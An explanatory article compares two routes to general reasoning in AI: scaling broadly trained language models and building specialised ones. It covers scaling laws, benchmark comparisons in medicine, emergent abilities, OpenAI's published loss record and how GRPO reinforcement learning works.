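# Scaling General Language Models or Training Specialised Ones as the Route to General Reasoning

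## What counts as a general or a specialised model

General reasoning is the ability to solve multi-step problems across many domains, including kinds of problem that were absent from a system's training. Developers pursue it either by training one large model on varied data and using it for every task, or by building and tuning separate systems for particular tasks. The first approach produced the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the second produced chess engines. Many commercial systems combine the two, because a developer can build a specialised model starting from someone else's general one.

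A general model is trained on broad data and used for many tasks without retraining for each. A specialised model has training data, a training objective or a design that its developers chose for a single task or domain. Both definitions are imprecise because of how developers make these models.

### How developers train a model

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a parameter or weight, that sets its strength. Large models have many billions of these weights. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, so anyone can train it further.

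Training a language model begins with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) over trillions of tokens of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Pretraining produces a base model, from which all later training starts.

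Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on worked examples of the wanted output, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When software can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who needed as few as 1,000 examples from leading models to do this. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy, it does more to spread existing abilities to other models than to create new ones.

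All such training can have side effects. A model may improve at tasks other than those it was trained on, which researchers call transfer. It may also lose earlier abilities after narrower training, which they call forgetting.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, after training has ended. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft Research study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, compares several ways to use it. The model can write out its reasoning step by step. It can make many independent attempts, from which a vote or a checker picks one, or it can revise an attempt after criticism. A rarer method, test-time training, updates the model's weights on the problem at hand before it answers. A model's harness is the software around it that supplies tools, stores its notes and selects among its attempts.

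### Levels of specialisation

The narrowest specialist is a small network trained from scratch to do one thing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was used in building a general model and can only score the quality of web pages. The team trained it on good examples, mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and used 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text as bad examples.

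A general model with extra training on a whole domain is closer to the specialised end of the range. MedGemma, for instance, is Google's open-weight Gemma model trained further on medical material. The extra training does not guarantee better performance. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), MedGemma models answered questions about Finnish patient records about as accurately as Gemma models of the same size.

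Developers can also tune a general model for a single task. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned general models to make predictions from hospital notes, such as whether a patient would be back within 30 days. They compared these with Lang1, a family of models they had pretrained on hospital records. Before tuning, both kinds did poorly on four of the five tasks. After tuning, a Lang1 model with one billion parameters beat tuned general models up to 70 times its size. Lang1 is itself only partly specialised, since 80 billion of its training tokens came from hospital notes and 627 billion from the internet.

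Developers can also specialise a general model without changing its weights. Medprompt, a procedure for medical exam questions, puts the model inside a hand-built harness that finds similar solved questions to show it, prompts it to reason step by step, and takes a vote over several runs with the answer options shuffled. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent with this procedure on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All the medical engineering is in the harness, so a developer can move it to a newer model without retraining.

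### Generality as a matter of degree

Developers of general models select the web text they train on. To choose the text for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture of topics. They scored them all on a suite of tests and fitted a statistical model to predict which mixture would do best. The chosen mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. When the team used a test suite weighted towards coding or mathematics instead, the same procedure produced a mixture that favoured that subject. Olmo 3 is therefore general relative to a list of tests that its makers drew up.

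Training data becomes more targeted in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve particular skills such as maths and reasoning. In Olmo 3's mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens, synthetic mathematics made up about 19 percent and code another 20. Hospital notes made up about 11 percent of Lang1's pretraining data. This comparison somewhat overstates Lang1's breadth, since Olmo 3 had already trained on nearly six trillion tokens of broader text, but it shows that the labels "general" and "specialised" are poor guides to what data a model was trained on.

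Some researchers would start targeting reasoning even earlier, during pretraining. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), a model trained on mathematical text had the lowest prediction error when worked reasoning made up a fifth of its data. Saving that material for later in training brought no benefit. The model had only 150 million parameters, so the best share may well be different for a large one.

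Official definitions do not settle which models are general and which are specialised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because users can adapt models like it to several tasks, including predicting how proteins interact. AlphaFold 3 is still specialised in the sense used here, because its developers chose its data and design for one domain. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act gives the rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions for large models that lack generality and smaller ones that have it.

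### Known tasks and unfamiliar ones

Arguments about the two routes often confuse the question of which system performs best on a task known in advance with the question of which system has abilities that carry over to tasks nobody trained it for. A chess engine is excellent at chess, but that ability doesn't carry over to other tasks.

It is hard to decide what counts as unfamiliar to a model. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on classifying how pairs of sentences relate, and treated a pair as unfamiliar if it came from a different genre than the training pairs. The change of genre made no difference to the comparison of learning methods, and one model did so well that the researchers suspected its earlier training had included the data. They found it much easier to separate familiar from unfamiliar data in artificial languages, where the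 experimenter writes the rules.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 620 questions from those that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. They had 149 American physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 without knowing which was which. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 21 points. On questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, OpenEvidence's margin was smaller, at 14 points. These results call for some caution because OpenEvidence itself ran the survey and only 1.2 percent of the physicians it contacted completed it.

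*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that a team at the NYU Langone hospital system had found the reverse, with general models beating OpenEvidence and a second specialised tool on 500 benchmark questions. OpenEvidence objected that the general models' training data contained the benchmarks. General models also did better on several measures when physicians graded answers to 100 real clinical questions collected by the team. Feng and colleagues note that those questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT service. Each kind of tool therefore won on questions typed by its own users. Eric Oermann, who led the NYU study, also co-wrote the Lang1 paper, in which the specialist won. The two results are compatible because predicting readmissions and answering doctors' questions are different tasks.

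So even on the known task, the hospital's choice depends on what its doctors ask. If the hospital also expects unforeseen requests, the evidence leans more towards general models. Feng and colleagues themselves warn that closely tailored tools may not generalise to other settings. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), specialised medical models for interpreting images generalised poorly to rare types of scan, and general models were a workable alternative. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

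### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparisons like these are unreliable when the systems differ in more than their route. The differences that matter most are in training compute, compute per answer, harness, data exposure and date.

A general model has usually been trained with far more compute than the specialised model it is compared with, so a better score may show only that more compute helps. A compute-matched comparison removes that advantage. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), clinical models beat general ones trained with a similar amount of compute, though all of them were tiny by present standards. General models may also do better because they are newer. Most of the medical models in *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, trailed general ones, partly because their developers had started from already outdated base models. Comparing a tuned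 model with its own base model avoids this age difference.

Compute per answer can matter as much as the choice of model. Testing models of early 2025, Balachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 48 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly on average, but got 74 percent right in at least one of five attempts. Luck accounts for part of the rise because the questions were multiple choice. Even so, a specialist allowed five tries, with a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, would look far better than the same model allowed one.

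The same care applies to the harness. Feng and colleagues gave the general models web search but little clinical prompting, so they present their result as a comparison of the systems a clinician would encounter. They leave open how well the underlying models could do with more engineering.

Data exposure matters most for claims about unfamiliar tasks. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports a search of the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on Meta's LLaMA. The tuned models did better than LLaMA on tasks with more than one example in that data, which weakens any claim that these tasks were new to them. Some developers now check for overlap between training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning.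 Outsiders can run such a check only if the developer releases the training data.

*When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) controlled more of these conditions than most studies. One teacher model answered the same 1.6 million prompts twice, once directly and once with its reasoning written out, and the team distilled the answers into students of five sizes from a single model family. At equal size, the students trained on reasoning usually did better, and on several kinds of task one with 3 billion parameters came close to a direct-answer student with 14 billion. But in accuracy relative to training compute, students trained only on reasoning were never the most efficient choice.

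The same experiment compared general training with training on mathematics alone. For students with more than 3 billion parameters, 300,000 mathematical examples with reasoning raised maths scores as much as 1.3 million general ones. On open-ended questions outside mathematics, only the largest maths-trained student did about as well as the generally trained ones.

### Measuring general reasoning

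Researchers measure general reasoning either by averaging scores over many benchmarks or by posing problems that the model cannot have seen. Averaging is partly justified because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, a pattern that statisticians summarise as a general factor. But an average can also hide large differences between tasks. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5 percent, close to the 80.2 percent of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it scored 81.7 percent on drawing up management plans, where the best general models reached about 96. General models are uneven across tasks too. In the eight kinds of test used by Balachandran and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched OpenAI's o1 on some and fell well behind on hard algorithmic problems.

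The surest way to keep a problem out of the training data is to write it after training has ended. All the models in that study did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the editions from 1983 to 2024, although the 2025 problems may also have been harder. For other tests, the team wrote programs that anyone can use to generate new problems at a chosen difficulty, such as finding the shortest route through a given number of points. A new route-planning problem is still of a familiar kind, though. In the ARC puzzles, which are grids of coloured squares that each follow a hidden rule, the designers tried to make every rule new.

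## The argument from scale and the laws behind it

Many AI researchers expect general models to replace systems built for particular tasks. Their case rests on a chain of claims that several people contributed over the years:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so developers can use far more of it every few years.
2. General methods, which learn from data instead of relying on knowledge that people write in, turn the extra computation into ability.
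3. Ability learned from broad data transfers to tasks that nobody trained the model for.
4. Any gain from specialising in one task is temporary, because the next general model overtakes it.
5. Effort therefore belongs in the general model.

The conclusion depends on the claim about transfer for unfamiliar tasks and on the claim about overtaking for known ones. Someone could accept the claim about transfer but reject the one about overtaking, holding that general models cope best with new kinds of problem while a specialist still does better on each familiar one.

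### Where the argument came from

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the claims about computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton argued that researchers usually work as if their computation were fixed, in which case building in their own knowledge of a task is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and recommended building in only search and learning, which can find the patterns in a task by themselves.

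These examples favour general methods, but a general method can still produce a specialised model. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi in 2017 by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. This is close to what Sutton recommends, yet DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Sutton's essay therefore supports the claims about computation but not the claim about transfer.

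The first strong evidence for transfer came from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested it by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, without changing any weights. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80 percent of the time, although it had been trained only to predict text. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, it scored 71.8. BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned for these tasks, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. Specialised tuning was still far ahead on known tasks in 2020, but a single set of weights could now attempt all of them.

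Many readers were unimpressed. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, recalls a consensus that training a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 had been a colossal waste for moderate gains. Gwern had read the result differently in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), noting that the increase in size had not brought the diminishing returns many people expected, and that the project was cheap compared with what governments and large companies can spend.

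Gwern also explained why predicting text should lead to reasoning. A small network first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, and each of these removes a large amount of prediction error. The remaining errors come from harder problems, such as whether a character in a story could know a certain fact, or which number follows an equals sign. The model can keep improving only by getting these right. On this view, a network learns to reason late in training, after it has used up the easier ways to predict better.

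The blogger nostalgebraist disagreed in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The post laid out the enthusiasts' argument, which starts from the premise that prediction error will keep falling as developers add compute and data, and objected mainly to the steps from lower error to intelligence. It forecast that larger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning but would stay weak at this compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". The mathematical results of 2026, described below, show that this forecast was wrong. But the models that produced them had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the results do not settle whether scaling text prediction would have been enough.

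### The scaling law

As models grow, their loss, a measure of prediction error, falls. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithm of this probability over every token in a test text. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct next token would have a loss of zero.

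Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and compute increase. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) refined this at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

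Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B set the size of the penalties for having a finite model and finite data, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those penalties shrink. The team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

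The team also trained a model named Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the two penalties shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so this improvement takes a hundred times as much computation. Each hundredfold increase halves the part of the loss that scale can still remove. In terms of Raschka's example, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14 percent to 16 percent.

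The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from one of the original figures and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. The published error margins were also implausibly narrow, because they would have required more than 600,000 training runs and the DeepMind team had probably made fewer than 500. The corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the predicted loss is about 1.97 for the Chinchilla-sized model and 1.89 for the larger one, so the same hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The form of the law held up, as did DeepMind's advice to increase parameters and data in about equal proportion.

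The law lets developers forecast the return on an investment before they make it, which specialised engineering rarely allows. But the formula does not require the data to be broad. It describes loss on text like the training text, and a network trained only on hospital notes would have its own curve, with different constants. The scaling law is evidence that more computation improves prediction, but it does not establish whether broad prediction helps with tasks outside the data.

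The constants also change as developers improve their methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given level of performance to halve, all between six and eight months. To look for the source of these gains, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. At the largest budget they used, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their models were tiny and their tests easy, so the split may differ at the frontier. If the split is similar there, much of the improvement people call scaling comes from choosing and cleaning text.

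### From lower loss to reasoning

Loss is an average over every token, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on a chain of reasoning, so two models with the same loss can differ in how well they predict those few. Soon after GPT-3 appeared, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* noted that tests such as question answering differ from the training task of predicting the next token, so future test scores can't be calculated directly from the scaling laws. It therefore extrapolated each benchmark separately from the scores of eight models of different sizes.

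Some abilities seemed impossible to predict from the performance of smaller models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of short sums and multiplications, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. Accuracy then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, the amount used to train the version with 13 billion parameters. Results from the smaller models alone would have suggested that scale did not improve arithmetic.

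Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p^10. As p improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1 percent to 11 percent to 60 percent, so a gradual improvement in the underlying ability looks like a leap on the graph. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which demands an exact match. When the team instead counted how many tokens in each answer were wrong, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size.

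This explains many of the jumps, but it helps less with forecasting than it might seem to. A nearly correct sum is no use to someone who needs a correct one, so for practical purposes the jump is real. Smoother scoring also doesn't remove every threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes and tested them throughout training. On several benchmarks, including school mathematics, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, which was about the same for each model size. This threshold remained under continuous measures.

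Developers can now forecast some results well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). But nobody has a table showing which loss brings which ability. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, remarked that no one had predicted where on the scale each capability would fall (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The dispute about emergence has therefore left the argument from scale only partly supported, because average performance improves predictably but nobody can predict when a particular kind of reasoning will appear.

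### The general factor across benchmarks

If broad training produces a single, widely usable ability, models' benchmark scores should share a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for one by applying methods from the study of human intelligence to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores were positively correlated and fitted a statistical model with one general factor and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Larger language models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns.

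Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reached a similar result in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Across about a hundred public models, a single dimension accounted for roughly 80 percent of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and three dimensions accounted for about 97 percent. Within each model family, position on these dimensions rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. The researchers could also use these dimensions to forecast harder abilities, including some described as emergent, from the performance of weaker models.

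The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into one number, its Capabilities Index. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Before September 2024, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, the best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026.

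The argument from scale predicts a general factor, but so do other explanations. Among children aged five to fifteen, reading skill and running speed are correlated because both improve with age, not because one ability underlies them. Budgets may similarly explain the correlation between models' scores. A developer with more money buys more mathematics data, code and medical text at the same time, so all the scores rise together even if training in one subject doesn't help with another. A correlation across finished models cannot separate the two explanations. Doing so requires changing the training in one subject and measuring performance in the others.

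The pattern also depends on the sample. Nearly all the models in these studies are general language models, and the tests are ones that their developers try to do well on. A chess engine would break the pattern, but the tests cannot be run on it. The index does include some specialists, but a single number describes them poorly. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model built for programming, scores about 96, while Yi-34B, a general model of similar size from the same month, scores 117. These scores do not show which of the two writes better code.

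Even among general models, the factor can have large exceptions. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for the recent acceleration in four measures of ability and found none in an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks. If so, part of the rise in the general index comes from training aimed at particular kinds of work.

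### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI released the data that outsiders had lacked for testing the argument on frontier models. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use loss to agree on shared safety limits, and published the company's own record to start the process. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also restates the argument from scale for current models. A model that predicts text well can compress it well, and vice versa. According to Pachocki, the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor on a very large body of data.

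Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the base-model losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how the lines are fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

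GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent, and the later model about 47 percent. These losses are far below Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than prose and the models divide text into tokens differently.

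The acceleration is surprising because the scaling law predicts that each tenfold increase in parameters and data will reduce loss by less than the one before. One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was widely reported to have had trouble scaling up its pretraining for about two years. After solving those problems, it could have applied two years of accumulated research and used idle computing power to scale up in several steps over the following months. If so, the steep line shows a delayed return to the old trend. Mowshowitz raises doubts about the measurement, because the models use different tokenisers and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small, but thinks the acceleration is unlikely to be an artefact.

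Another reason for care in using the record as evidence about general ability is that the test text is all code. A developer who raised the share of code in its pretraining data would lower this loss even if the model didn't improve in other subjects. Raschka mentions that share as one of the ordinary decisions that may produce pretraining gains. Cotra and Denain's steep line could therefore reflect some specialisation within a general model.

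Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153. GPT-4o and o3 show the same pattern within a single year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that their losses were about equal while their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Epoch's own table has 129 and 147), and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, makes this a main objection to using loss as a yardstick in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

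Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) measures this for open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base models predict text equally well, scores on Epoch's index still rise over time at 52 percent of the speed of the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material, which reduces the concern about testing on code alone. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to leading companies' closed models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress came from something other than better prediction.

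The reverse puzzle appeared in 2026, when loss fell quickly but the capability indices showed no matching change in trend. In a December research note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional tokens while answering. The indices allow long answers, so long reasoning can raise a model's score, as can a strong base model. In this account, pretraining is one of two sources of ability, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over the years.

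The record strengthens the claim that general methods turn computation into ability, but it complicates the claim that this ability comes from broad data. Pretraining still produces gains, yet for nearly three years most of OpenAI's progress came from a stage of training in which developers choose the tasks.

### Objections and replies

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people still built in their knowledge, but in different places. People designed the convolutional networks behind the advances in image recognition to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. They also assemble the enormous training sets, which are often larger than any child needs to learn the same thing. Brooks added that Moore's law was slowing and that computation uses energy, so a fair comparison should count all the resources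 a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

The example of image recognition has since moved in Sutton's favour. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested a network with much less of this built-in structure. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when trained on a moderate number of images, but matched or beat them after pretraining on a very large number. Built-in knowledge was a substitute for data and lost its value once data was plentiful, which implies that a specialised design can still help where data is scarce. Brooks's point about hidden human effort has held up better, since Patel and Han traced most of the efficiency gains they measured to better data. Advocates of scaling can reply that cleaning web text once improves the model on every task, whereas engineering a medical harness helps with only one.

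Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general ability has to be in one model. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) forecast that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would build new ones, and as developers automated more of that work, a request for an unfamiliar task would lead to a new specialised service. General ability would then belong to the whole collection. Drexler accepted that some services need broad knowledge, because translating a text requires knowledge of its subject.

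GPT-3 appeared the following year and counted against part of this forecast. It handled new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no development step, and the large companies later sold a single model for translation, programming and conversation. But Drexler's forecast concerned the system as a whole, and a general model that uses tools and delegates parts of a job to other models somewhat resembles a collection of services. People now disagree about whether the separate parts need different training or can be copies of the same general model with different instructions.

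A further objection is that the supply of text is finite. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. In the scaling law, if D is fixed, no increase in N can bring the loss below E + B/D^b. With the corrected constants, that limit is about 1.83 for 300 trillion tokens, very close to the irreducible 1.82. Taken literally, the law implies that more text of the same kind would do little to improve a model trained on all public text. However, this extrapolates the formula far beyond the data used to fit it, and an average over web pages can hide large gaps in rare subjects.

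Developers can also get more from the text they have. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as having new text, after which the benefit faded. Synthetic data adds to the supply, as it did for the mathematics in Olmo 3. Neither method provides private information. The hospital notes used to train Lang1 were never on the public web, so general developers cannot replace them by filtering web pages more carefully. The data limit therefore hurts the general route most on known tasks with private records, where the owner of a specialised model may hold the only copy.

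Sutton, the most unexpected critic, doubted in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they also absorb an enormous amount of human knowledge, and the lesson was that systems built on human knowledge eventually lose to systems that learn for themselves. A language model learns what a person would say next. It lacks a goal in the world and correction from what actually happens, both of which Sutton thinks an intelligent system needs in order to learn. Sutton expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models.

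Patel replied that the two kinds of learning work together. Learning from human text enables a model to make sensible attempts at a mathematics problem, and only then can it learn from success and failure. The reasoning models developed after 2024 support this, because their developers applied reinforcement learning to language models already trained on most of the web. Sutton's doubt remains serious for the long run, but it does little to support the case for specialised systems, because a program that learns from experience may be as general as GPT-3 or as narrow as AlphaZero, depending on what experience it gets.

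### What each side predicts

Supporters of scale predict that, on tasks known in advance, a specialised system's lead over general models will shrink with each new general release and then disappear, unless the developer rebuilds the system from a newer base model. Critics who follow Brooks or Drexler expect some leads to last, especially where the specialist has private data or the task suits a design that general models lack. Distinguishing these views takes repeated comparisons on the same task over several years, with both systems up to date each time.

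If the argument from scale is right, a broadly trained model will beat a narrowly trained one of equal compute on unfamiliar tasks, and improvements in the general model will appear even on tests that no developer targeted. If the general factor instead reflects broad spending, gains will cluster in the subjects that developers trained on, chiefly mathematics and programming, and scores on tests like WeirdML will lag. The most direct test is to train a model further on one subject and measure its performance on the others.

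The two sides also disagree about which systems will dominate. Gwern hypothesises that it will be a single large network with little task-specific machinery. Drexler forecasts that a system of separately trained parts will do better than one model given the same total compute. Sutton's 2025 position would gain support if a system that learned mostly from its own experience, with little or no human text, surpassed language models across many domains.

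## Reinforcement learning on reasoning and how far it transfers

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of gains came from reinforcement learning and other post-training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is hard to classify as either route. Developers choose the training problems, as they would for a specialised model, but they still produce one model for every task.

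### How a training step works

A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, set it out as a sequence that training repeats many times:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight or sixteen.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
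3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the weights makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If the model succeeds six times instead, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. A correct answer therefore changes the model more when the problem is one it usually fails.

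If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the average of 1, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes filtering out such problems during training. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on problems of medium difficulty gave the best average maths scores for all three models tested.

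The algorithm also limits the size of each update. With a typical limit of 20 percent, if a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, the algorithm stops rewarding increases in that probability above 0.12. Some developers add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

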